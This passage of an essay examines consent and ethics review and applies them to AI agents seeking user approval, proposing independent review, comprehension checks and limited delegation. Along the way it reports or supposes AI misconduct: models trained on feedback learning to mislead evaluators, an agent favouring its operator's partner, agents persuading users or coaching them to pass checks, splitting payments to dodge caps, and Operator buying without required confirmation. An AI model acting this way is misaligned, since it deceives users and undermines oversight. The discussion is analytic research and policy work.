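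In 2009 GAO tested committees' decisions more directly by inventing a medical device and submitting a fake study of it to three commercial committees. One committee approved the study and later closed. Three committees are far too few to estimate how often committees would approve such a study, but the method is promising. Regulators could send many committees realistic proposals with serious planted flaws and count how many flaws each committee found.

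The methods GAO said regulators could consider included mock proposals, audits of meetings and surveys of participants. Officials met with experts several times to discuss how to measure effectiveness. GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented, although the health department had not adopted any new measure.

### Who sits on the committee and who pays for it

A committee needs to understand both the science and the people who might take part. Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* and found gaps in both. Members often lacked expertise in specialized fields, and many said they knew too little about ethics. Scientists tended to dominate discussions. Lay members mostly focused on the consent form and relied on the scientists to judge the rest of the study.

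Lack of expertise can make a committee too strict as well as too lenient. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a 2009 study in which Rob Knight moved a cotton swab from one person's skin or mouth to another's to see how many bacteria traveled with it, a risk he compared to kissing someone's hand. His committee worried that participants would get AIDS, which does not spread through skin contact. Committees may invite outside experts to advise them, and Tumilty and colleagues report that this helps. Nobody seems to know how often committees do it.

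Committees also have conflicts of interest. Members may not vote on a study in which they have a personal stake, but a university committee still belongs to an institution that wants research grants. Commercial committees earn money by reviewing studies, and private equity firms have invested in some of them. These independent committees reviewed 25 percent of the research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, according to the GAO. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 7 percent of its inspections of them, compared with 4 percent for committees of all kinds. The difference is a good reason to inspect these committees more often, though it doesn't show that the profit motive caused the problems. The FDA now plans to inspect them at least once every five years.

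### How committees make consent forms worse

American rules require a consent form to begin with a short summary of the key information and to help people understand why they might or might not want to join the study. Committees often work against this by adding untested standard paragraphs. Lay members may concentrate on the form because it is the part of a study they feel able to judge. In *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment*, a British doctor complained that committees feel "they always need to adjust patient information leaflets" to justify their role.

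This habit also makes it harder to find out which forms would work better. Emanuel and colleagues found that a medium-length form improved comprehension, but they tested it on people who were not patients, partly because committees often restrict tests of shorter forms on real patients. When each hospital's committee adds its own paragraphs, researchers can't compare the same two forms across a large trial.

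The federal regulations expressly allow a committee to observe the consent process or send someone else to do so, although Emanuel and colleagues think committees can review only the consent form. A committee would probably learn more by listening to a few consent conversations and asking participants afterward what they had understood than by editing the form again.

### The case for abolishing committees

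Carl Schneider, who wrote with Ben-Shahar against mandated disclosure, makes a similar case against ethics committees in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, he called the system "fundamentally misconceived" and argued that better management could not fix it. He said committees follow vague principles, need not justify their decisions, and regulate more research than they can competently review.

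Schneider also thinks committees have a strong incentive to say no. If a committee approves a study that goes wrong, it may face lawsuits, federal penalties and public embarrassment. If it blocks a useful study, the patients who would have benefited will never know. The researcher will know, but can't risk antagonizing a committee that has power over their future work. This incentive opposes the financial pressure to approve studies, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

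Schneider cites reports that dealing with ethics committees can consume 15 percent of the budget of a multi-site study, but delay may matter more than money. As an invented example, suppose a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year if it works, and ethics review delays it by six months. If it does work, the delay loses 500 lives. If only one in ten such treatments works, the expected loss is 50 lives for each one tested. Review may not delay a treatment at all if researchers are also waiting for money or supplies. But a committee that considers only the risks to participants will not count the deaths that a delay does cause.

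Schneider would instead punish researchers who do wrong, as the law does with doctors and journalists. A doctor can try an unproven treatment on a patient without asking a committee, and doctors' mistakes hurt far more people than research does.

The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. Doctors are supposed to choose what is best for the patient, but researchers often aren't, and many participants don't realize this. Punishment also depends on someone discovering the wrong. The men in the Tuskegee study could not sue over a deception they didn't know about, and a trial participant who gets sicker may never learn whether the drug or the disease was responsible.

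Schneider's argument is much stronger for interviews and surveys, where people can usually judge the risks themselves and stop answering if they don't like a question. George Annas, a health lawyer, agrees in *Research Censorship on Campus*, his review of Schneider's book, that committees should not review surveys and interviews of adults. He calls much of Schneider's case compelling but wants to reform committees rather than abolish them. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* also opposes dismantling the system.

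Annas would give most of the seats to members of the public, arguing that a researcher who can't explain a study to them won't be able to explain it to participants. He would also open meetings to the public and either limit consent forms to a page of essential information or replace them with video recordings of the consent process. Researchers could appeal to a national body that publishes its reasons. Published decisions would make committees more consistent and easier to criticize. A public majority might be riskier, since lay members already tend to defer to scientists, and adding more would not help a committee notice that a trial is too small.

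Schneider is right that there is no good evidence that committees protect participants, but nor is there any that punishment alone would. A survey is likely to do so little harm that even a short delay for review may not be worthwhile. In the first human test of a new drug, a participant could die before anyone had grounds to punish the researcher, so it makes sense to keep prior review for such tests while finding out how well it works.

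## Where an AI system asking for approval resembles a doctor or adviser and where it differs

Suppose an AI system that manages a woman's finances offers to move her mortgage to a new lender and asks her to approve. She is in much the same position as a patient or an investor. The system has compared far more loans than she has. It also writes the explanation she relies on, so she may never hear about a penalty for early repayment unless the system mentions it. If the loan turns out badly, the company behind the system can point out that she agreed to it. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists using consent to absolve the party that asks for it as a misuse.

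Programmers who use AI agents are already in this position. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation." This person ran the available tests and accepted the code.

### How well people judge an AI system's work

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In some tasks the agent's program contained a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where participants failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

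Most participants did check the work. In one task, the program was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example that came with the task would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these they did only something general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases they produced evidence of the defect and didn't realize what it meant.

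*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) tested people further outside their field. Twenty professionals, including designers and product managers, were observed using an AI agent to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up a stand-in for leaving from some of the measurements, then predicted it from the same measurements. The resulting accuracy of about 90 percent or more therefore did not show that the model could predict who would leave.

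None of the data-science novices noticed this circularity in their own model, and only two experts did. Experts averaged 51 percent on questions about the work they had just produced, and novices averaged 22 percent. The instructions had said that the data lacked this information, but afterward five of the 12 novices and three of the eight experts could not say whether the data included it. People who were more comfortable delegating to AI felt more confident in the result, but their work was no better. One designer sent the agent two prompts, one of which asked whether the work met the requirements, and ended up with a complete report but scored zero for understanding it.

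Both studies are small, and participants had little at stake. A woman deciding about her own mortgage might check more carefully. But checking would be harder for her, because she can't try out a 20-year loan the way a programmer can run a program several times before accepting it.

Experts also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. Suppose 100 of an AI system's 1,000 proposals are faulty and its user does as well as these experts. She rejects 44 faulty proposals and 90 good ones. Of the 866 she approves, 56 are faulty, or about 6.5 percent. Her review has lowered the error rate from 10 percent, but her approval doesn't guarantee that a proposal is sound.

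The way a system presents its work also affects how well people judge it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its full answer. Search results alone neither misled nor helped them, perhaps because they ignored the results. Whoever writes the explanation can therefore influence the decision without saying anything false.

### When approval becomes a training signal

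A surgeon may play down a risk to get a signature, but nobody adjusts surgeons' wording over thousands of consultations to get as many signatures as possible. Developers do something close to this with AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a system's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They adjust the system to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If the judges overlook some errors, a wrong answer that looks right can score as highly as a correct one.

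Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known test of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a system to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Training barely changed how often the system was right, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. Among other things, the system had learned to invent supporting evidence.

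These figures are probably too high. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the experiment. Their full post on ICLR Blogposts reports that in 86 to 88 percent of the examples, the system received too little of the story to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. When they fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and used a newer system, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

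The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about how far ordinary training teaches systems to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they add that this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. A click on "approve" is feedback from a user, so a developer who rewarded a system for getting its proposals approved would be repeating the riskier kind of training.

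### Safeguards that AI systems lack

Patients and investors benefit from other people's expertise even when they understand little. Other doctors can dispute a surgeon's account of a risk in court, and an ethics committee can call in a specialist. If an AI system knows more than every human expert about a decision, nobody can give a reliable second opinion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which collected judgments from more than 420 people, notes that AI often outperforms unaided human oversight. It proposes combining the two because people and AI systems tend to make different mistakes.

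A proposal can still be easier to check than to produce. Any competent mortgage broker could tell the woman whether her new loan is reasonable, even if the broker could never have compared as many loans as the system did. The lack of human experts is a bigger problem when a proposal's effects take years to appear, or when only someone as capable as the system could recognize a mistake.

Another missing safeguard is knowledge of what the other party wants. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company knows it and can disclose it. A developer can disclose its commercial deals, but not an aim that its system acquired by accident in training. The law requires human agents to tell the people they act for any material facts they know. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows," and that scientists have not settled whether such agents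 report their knowledge accurately.

Even known conflicts of interest may stay hidden from the person giving approval. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which someone tells an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds offers at $425 and $450 and chooses the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. Everything the agent tells the buyer may be true, and the price is within the limit, so the buyer has no reason to object and may wrongly assume that the agent chose the offer for their benefit. Trial participants make a similar mistake when they assume that researchers chose a treatment for their benefit, but the researchers at least know how they chose it and can explain.

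The legal safeguards are also weaker. A doctor who deceives patients may lose a license or have to pay damages. AI agents have no general equivalent of a medical license, and Riedl and Desai note that financial and criminal penalties can't discipline software as they can a person. Kolt doubts that rewards such as profit-sharing will work on agents that may not care about money. But the companies that run these agents do care about money, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions an airline that was liable for wrong advice its chatbot gave a passenger. It is much less settled who should pay when the user approved the action that harmed her.

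### What an AI system can do better than a doctor

An AI system has some advantages over a doctor with ten minutes for each patient. It can explain a loan as many times as a user wants, at any hour, without making her feel she is wasting its time. Hospital staff found teach-back awkward and time-consuming, but a system could use it every time. It could also fit the explanation to each user. *Montgomery* requires doctors to mention risks that matter to the individual patient, and a standard form can't be tailored that way. If the system knows that the user plans to move in two years, it can put the early-repayment penalty first.

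Testing could become routine as well, because an AI system could ask each user a few questions before any important approval.

Finally, a system can keep a full record of what it said and what the user did. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who recognized a hidden defect had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, but the two groups hardly differed in confidence. A record of how long a user spent on a proposal, and what she opened or tested, may therefore be better evidence of informed approval than how confident she says she is.

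An AI system can also use all these advantages to persuade the user. A system that never tires can keep asking until she gives in, and one that has detailed information about her can find the argument most likely to persuade her. If it writes its own comprehension test, it can leave out the question that would expose a problem. Records also won't help if nobody can read them all. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will work for agents that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret.

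The user's patience is limited too. In the programming study, participants caught half of the hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. When the agent completed a task correctly between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they caught only one of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so it may be due to chance, but it fits what participants said in interviews. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If a system is nearly always right, its user may have stopped checking by the time it makes a serious mistake.

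### Writing about consent and AI

Singh argues that AI agents can act responsibly only if they obtain valid consent from their users, and sets out nine conditions for it. The consent must be visible, freely given and based on true beliefs. The person giving it must be competent, pay attention and intend to consent. The consent must also meet legal requirements such as a minimum age, and the party asking for it must not dominate or mislead the person.

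Software can easily record a click or check an age, but an agent would need a long conversation with someone to find out whether she has true beliefs or is paying attention. Singh thinks current methods are poorly equipped for this. Singh's slides also require the beliefs to be "true and complete," which seems too strict, because it would invalidate most of the consents that patients and trial participants give. Dougherty's standard, that people must grasp the main risks, benefits and alternatives, is more realistic.

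Alignment researchers seem to have written little about consent. The AI Alignment Forum's topic page, *Consent*, lists only three posts, including Ramana Kumar's *Consent across power differentials*. Power differentials are a hard problem for Singh's conditions, because a system that runs someone's accounts, messages and calendar may have more power over her than any lender does.

Alignment researchers have discussed a system that takes no action until it is confident that its user wants the action and understands what will follow. Such a system would be less likely to carry out an instruction in some disastrous way that the user never imagined. But it would need a fairly detailed model of the user to respect her consent. It would have to estimate what she believes and wants, and decide which consequences she needs to understand, since every action has far more than anyone could list. Asking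 about everything would make the system useless, because nobody wants to approve each keystroke.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) raises a more basic objection, which is that intent alignment treats a person's wishes as fixed when AI systems can change them. A system can succeed by doing what its user wants or by nudging her toward wanting something easier, and it can do the latter without seeking power or lying. In the paper's simulations, AI systems drastically shifted people's values even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

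These simulations are simple, so they show that the problem is possible but not how likely it is. If it occurs, approval loses much of its value as a safeguard. After a year of suggestions from the same system, the woman may genuinely approve a mortgage she would have rejected at the start.

Mitelut and colleagues want systems to have a separate goal of preserving people's long-term ability to control their own lives. They also argue that AI systems, not humans, must increasingly judge whether this ability is at risk. A system would then have to judge much more than whether its user wants a cheaper loan.

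### Borrowing from the law of agency

Agency law governs people, such as lawyers and company directors, who act on behalf of others, and it doesn't rely on the client approving each step. Kolt considers a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website, without specifying what it may sell or how it may advertise. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably, sometimes ask for clarification, and act loyally for the client's benefit. Because of the duty of loyalty, the client doesn't have to forbid every possible abuse in advance.

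Kolt thinks that translating this duty for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem. He raises the possibility of presuming that an agent is disloyal unless it can show how its actions promote the user's interests. This would put the burden of proof on the agent, which has more information than the user. But the agent would be arguing for its own loyalty, and a system that had learned to persuade would do this well.

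Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, rather than apply its rules for human agents directly to software. Some of the tools for this already exist. An AI agent usually deals with a shop or bank through an application programming interface (API), which accepts only certain requests. A bank can therefore block a payment above a set limit, whatever the agent is trying to do. This is more direct control than the threat of punishment gives over a human agent.

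An interface can't distinguish a good mortgage from a bad one if the user has authorized both. Desai and Riedl accept that loyalty needs separate treatment, and they want developers to add it to the usual training aims of making systems helpful, honest and harmless. An agent could seem to meet those three standards while favoring its owner's business partners. They also want agents to explain their actions beforehand, so that users can prevent mistakes as well as correct them. This again raises the question of whether users will understand the explanation.

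### From failed consent to value judgments

The history of consent seems to raise a problem for intent alignment, which was attractive partly because it seemed not to require an AI system to judge what is good for its user. If people understand too little for their approval to protect them, they need other protections, such as a suitability duty. But an adviser can't judge whether something suits a client without knowing what is good for her, so an AI system with the same duty would have to judge its user's interests as well as follow her wishes.

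The argument is correct that consent is often too thin, but the alternatives require less than it implies. Protections in medicine, finance and consumer law differ greatly in what they require someone to know about the person being protected.

| Protection | What the system must know about the user | Who judges what is good for her |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, such as a cap on late fees | Nothing | Lawmakers |
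| Review by an independent body | Little, because the reviewers examine the proposal | The reviewers set limits, and she decides within them |
| Duty of loyalty | What she asked for | She does |
| Suitability duty | Her goals, finances and tolerance for risk | She sets the goals, and the system checks the fit |
| Best-interest duty | Also how she would trade one goal against another | The system, unless it asks her |

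A cap on late fees protects borrowers without anyone needing to know anything about them. Lawmakers had to make a value judgment to set the cap, but they did so in public and can change it. In Riedl and Desai's example, a loyal agent needs to know only that the buyer would rather pay $425 than $450 for the same item. To check whether the woman's mortgage suits her, the system may also need only one fact about her plans and one about the loan. If she plans to move in two years and the loan has a large penalty for repaying within three, it doesn't suit her.

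To follow a borrower's wishes, an AI system needs some of the same knowledge it needs to check whether a loan suits her. If she asks for "a better mortgage," the system must find out whether she wants smaller payments now or less interest in total, and asking about her plans helps it do that.

A best-interest duty is more demanding because the system must compare alternatives that are each better in some ways. It can ask the user which she prefers, but people answer such questions carelessly, and her answers may reflect what the system has already told her. The argument is strongest for these comparisons and for long, open-ended tasks in which the system makes many choices the user never sees.

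A system could also disagree with her without overruling her. Like an EU adviser, it could decline to recommend a loan and explain why, but still arrange it if she insists. Some requests may be harmful enough for it to refuse. A client whose broker refuses can try another, but if most people depend on a few similar AI systems, a refusal by those systems would work like a ban. That is a reason for someone other than the system or its developer to decide what it must refuse.

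The main danger is a system that overrides a person's clear and informed instruction with its own view of what is good for them. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that a truly safe AI system might serve people's well-being better by choosing their goals for them than by pursuing the goals they chose. Dina McLellan, an obstetrician, reasoned similarly about her patient Nadine Montgomery, and could keep Montgomery from choosing a caesarean only by leaving her uninformed.

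## An approval procedure for AI systems built from these precedents

People can often judge what a decision would mean for their own lives, even when they can't judge whether an expert's proposal is sound. An AI system could therefore ask its user to approve only what she can judge, and rely on other safeguards for the rest. The six-step procedure here borrows those safeguards from medicine, finance, consumer law and research. Nobody seems to have tested the six steps together, and every step has weaknesses.

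Suppose a woman's bicycle shop owes $120,000 at 9 percent interest, with five years left to pay. She tells her AI agent that she is struggling with the monthly payments. The agent proposes a new ten-year loan at 7 percent, which would cut the payments by about $1,100 a month. The new lender wants her house as security and requires her to use its bookkeeping service, so the agent would also move her 4,000 customers' records to that service. The agent asks her to approve the whole plan with one click.

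| Step | Precedent | Part of the proposal it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bar actions that no approval can authorize | Non-waivable terms | A clause letting the bookkeeping service sell customer records; a clause releasing the agent's developer from liability for negligence |
| 2. Send high-stakes proposals to an independent reviewer | Research ethics committees | The loan's full cost and the plan for moving the records |
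| 3. Impose a duty of care, whether or not she approves | Suitability and best-interest duties | Whether the shop can afford the payments; whether the records arrive intact |
| 4. Ask her about the preference-sensitive part | Decision aids | Whether lower payments are worth a higher total cost and a risk to her house |
| 5. Count her approval only after a comprehension check | Teach-back and research on the therapeutic misconception | Whether she understands the cost and what the agent was trying to achieve |
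| 6. Allow explicit, limited and revocable delegation | Patients who leave decisions to a doctor | Monthly payments and the routine copying of records |

### Actions that approval cannot authorize

The agent has to remove the two barred clauses before the owner sees the proposal. She can't agree on her customers' behalf to the sale of their records, and hardly anyone who understood the negligence clause would want it. If the lender insists on selling the records, the agent must find another lender.

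*Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) makes a similar argument about hospitals. A patient's consent can't justify using an AI tool that the doctor has good reason to think is faulty, because patients can't assess or fix the fault. A hospital should ask which uses need the patient's consent only after it has established that the tool is safe, effective and fair. For the same reason, the bar and the independent review come before the owner's approval.

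Fixed rules can also block beneficial actions. A rule against ever deleting customer records would prevent a disastrous mistake, but would also stop the agent from deleting a customer's details when the customer asks. The list of barred actions should therefore be short, and someone other than the developer should be able to revise it.

Researchers could test the prohibition by instructing agents to take forbidden actions, sometimes with the user's approval, and counting how many the agents carry out. They should also ask specialists how many of the blocked actions would have been beneficial.

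### Independent review

A proposal should go to a reviewer if it could cost the owner a large share of what she has, would be hard to reverse, or could seriously harm other people. That would include refinancing the shop but not ordering inner tubes. OpenAI's *Operator system card*, which describes an early agent that could use websites, similarly sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it.

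The shop's reviewer might be a loan specialist who uses an AI system from a different company. The specialist could reject the plan or demand changes but could not accept it on the owner's behalf. Here, the specialist finds that the agent left out a $2,400 fee for repaying the old loans early. The specialist also asks for a shorter loan as a comparison and tells the agent to keep the old records until someone has checked the copies.

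A less capable reviewer may adopt the agent's view. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option, and the specialists didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The result would be the same if the agent had settled 72 percent of the decisions and the specialists had split evenly on the rest (72 + 14 = 86).

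A reviewer should therefore record an opinion of the loan before reading the agent's argument. Researchers could test whether this helps by planting flaws in proposals and varying when reviewers see the argument. Regulators could also check reviewers regularly with planted flaws, a method government auditors once used on ethics committees.

An automated reviewer may be much better than the user at catching some dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's programming agent. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

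Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so real users might be more careful. A bad loan is also harder to recognize than an obviously dangerous command. An automated reviewer built on the same model as the agent might miss the same problems, which is a good reason to use a different company's system for the review.

Agents produce too much for people to review all of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all their agents' output. But having a specialist spend three hours on the shop's loan at $100 an hour would cost only 0.25 percent of the amount borrowed. The owner or a public fund should probably pay the specialist, since a reviewer who depends on the developer for work has a reason to approve.

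### A duty of care that survives approval

The company that runs the agent should be responsible for a careless proposal even if the owner approves it. If the agent ignored the shop's poor winter sales and recommended payments the shop couldn't meet, or lost half the customer records in the move, the company could not use her approval as a defense. The duty would also continue after she agreed, so if the lender raised the rate before the loan was signed, the agent would have to stop and tell her.

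Lawmakers would need to write this duty to include small firms, which much consumer law leaves out. The Truth in Lending Act, for instance, does not cover business loans, even though the owner of a bicycle shop may know no more about finance than any other borrower.

A duty of care can make companies too cautious. The agent's company might refuse to serve small shops, or allow the agent to recommend only the most conventional loans. Carelessness might also be hard to prove if nobody can reconstruct why the agent chose this lender. The best evidence would come from comparing similar firms with and without the protection, as economists did with annuities. Researchers would need to measure what the firms paid, how many defaulted, and how many could no longer get help.

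### The part that depends on the owner's values

Once the specialist has corrected the figures, the owner gets three options.

| | Keep the present loans | Seven-year loan | Ten-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Monthly payment | $2,491 | $1,811 | $1,393 |
| Total interest and fees | $29,500 | $34,500 | $49,600 |
| Could she lose her house if she can't pay? | No | Yes | Yes |

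The ten-year loan has a lower interest rate than her current loans but costs about $20,000 more, because she would owe the money for twice as long. It could still be the right choice if the shop would otherwise close. Only she can say how much she minds risking her house or whether she wants her lender to see her sales, so the system needs to ask her about those, but it doesn't need to ask her how to encrypt the records.

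People seem to pay more attention to questions about what they want. According to Anthropic, users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of its plans. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because most of the single actions are probably safe and a user may reject a plan just to change a detail. But users can have an opinion about a plan even when they would have none about many of the individual commands.

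The danger is that someone will mistake a question of values for a technical one. An agent could treat the length of the loan as a detail, much as doctors once treated the decision to mention a risk as purely medical. Researchers could show owners the choices an agent made without asking them and count how many the owners would have wanted to make themselves. They could also check whether owners choose the loan that fits their stated priorities, which is how trials of decision aids measure success.

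### Checking what the owner understood

Suppose the owner chooses the ten-year loan because the agent recommended it. Before her approval counts, she answers two teach-back questions:

1. "How would you explain to your accountant what this loan will cost you, compared with the loans you have now?"
2. "What was the agent trying to achieve when it recommended this loan, and who else gains if you take it?"

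She answers the question about cost well. She says she will pay about $1,100 less each month but about $20,000 more overall, and could lose her house. When asked about the agent's aim, she says it worked out what was best for the shop. But the agent had looked only for the lowest monthly payment, because she had complained about her payments. Its developer also earns a commission from the lender.

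She has failed the check, although she understands every figure. Her mistake resembles that of a trial participant who can define randomization but assumes the researchers will choose the right drug for her. Her approval doesn't count, so the agent signs nothing and moves no records. It explains its aim again in different words, and she then gets a new question about whether the agent's ranking of the loans included the risk to her house. She realizes that it didn't. She chooses the seven-year loan, which still saves her $680 a month.

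An agent could also coach people to pass a teach-back test. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked their specialists to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Most remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Many of them would probably have passed the test, even though a coin flip had determined what the agent argued for.

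Someone other than the agent's developer should therefore write and grade the questions, and the agent should not see them in advance. Some questions should require the owner to work out something the agent hasn't explained, such as what would happen to the loan if she sold the shop in three years. The developer should not reward the agent when people pass or when they approve.

A trial of the check should randomly assign people to review proposals with or without it, and plant serious flaws in some of the proposals. It should then compare how many flawed proposals and how many good ones each group rejects. High pass rates on the check would not show that it works.

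The check could harm the owner if she needs money by Friday to pay her staff. People with less education would probably fail more often, and some would lose a loan that would have helped them. Someone who fails twice should get help from a human adviser. In the meantime, the agent could do something easy to reverse, such as asking the owner's current lender to postpone a payment.

### Limited delegation

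The owner doesn't want to approve every payment on the new loan, so she lets the agent pay this lender up to $1,850 a month for six months. She also lets it copy customer records in batches. The agent may not borrow more, offer other property as security, or delete the old records. It must give her two days' notice before doing anything she can't undo, and she can cancel its authority at any time.

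People tend to broaden permissions like these because they get tired of giving them. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of the programming agent Kiro approved 97.1 percent of its requests in one week. In 13.4 percent of sessions, users had turned approvals off from the start. Kiro now offers an automated review that approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user.

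An agent could also get around a limit on each payment by splitting one large payment into several small ones, so the owner should cap the total too. Cancelling a permission may not do what she expects. In ChatGPT, for example, changing an app's permission does not disconnect the app from the user's account, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, so she would have to disconnect it separately.

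Researchers could check whether delegation stays limited by asking owners a month later what their agents are allowed to do and comparing the answers with the actual settings. They could also measure how long an agent keeps acting after its user cancels.

### Confirmation rules in consumer agents

Consumer agents already have parts of this procedure. ChatGPT users can choose whether it asks before every action, only before making changes, or only before riskier actions. OpenAI says that actions such as sending a message, making a purchase or sharing sensitive financial information may need extra review. ChatGPT may refuse some requests without letting the user approve them. Users with some personal accounts can choose "Always allow," except for actions that require additional safety review.

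OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, follow a similar pattern. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own and can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before it acts.

Spending money requires stricter approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase an agent makes. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with something like a fingerprint or a face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

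A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved a purchase, but not of whether that person understood it. The wallet also preserves the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. If the owner misunderstood what she bought, those protections may help her more than the fingerprint does, but they wouldn't help her with a bad loan.

A confirmation rule is also useless if the agent doesn't follow it. In early 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator bought eggs for a journalist without asking, although OpenAI required it to confirm purchases. OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of the company's safeguards, the NZ Herald reported.

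Anthropic has moved away from asking users for approval. In its programming agent's automatic mode, now the default for most users, a second model reviews actions instead of the user, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. This automated check should never approve actions classed as "hard denies," such as sending secrets to outsiders. Users can still switch modes or run the command themselves, so a hard deny restricts the agent more than the user.

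Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. This is sensible if such reviews are rare, but Anthropic's own test suggests that people who have already approved 50 requests will miss almost everything. None of these companies appears to check whether users understand a proposal or what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

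Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, avoid relying on them too much, and stop them. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect in July delayed it. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the amendments were still a proposal, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

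Even then, the Act might not help the shop owner much. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the Act treats systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" as high-risk. This could cover a lender's system that assesses the owner personally, but perhaps not one that assesses only her company. Her own agent probably falls outside this category because it chooses among loans and doesn't judge anyone's creditworthiness.

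Where Article 14 applies, the person overseeing the system normally works for the organization that uses it. A bank employee's check of an automated credit decision is closer to independent review than to consent, although the employee isn't independent of the bank.

### Financial regulators on AI agents

Britain's FCA said in March 2026 that it would consider whether payments by AI agents need new rules. Payment Expert (2026) reported that questions of consent and liability remained unresolved across the industry. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that Britain's existing identity checks are designed for payments that a person starts, so they don't suit an agent that makes many payments on someone's behalf.

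The most detailed official discussion is *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the FCA's board. It distinguishes a person who approves an agent's key steps from one who sets limits in advance and only observes the results. Mills expects financial firms to automate more of the actions that are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls on those that involve a lot of money or matter to the customer. Mills also warns that human oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the system too readily.

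The report's recommendations on delegation closely match the procedure's last step. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the report says consumers must be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority." A lender could then check that the shop owner's agent had her permission to refinance, and for how much.

Responsibility for the agent's advice is less settled. Mills found that about 26 percent of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few realize the formal routes to compensation won't apply. The FCA plans to review which activities it regulates but to leave the Consumer Duty unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. If general-purpose agents stay outside the FCA's rules, an agent could choose a regulated lender for a customer without owing her the duty of care that the lender owes.
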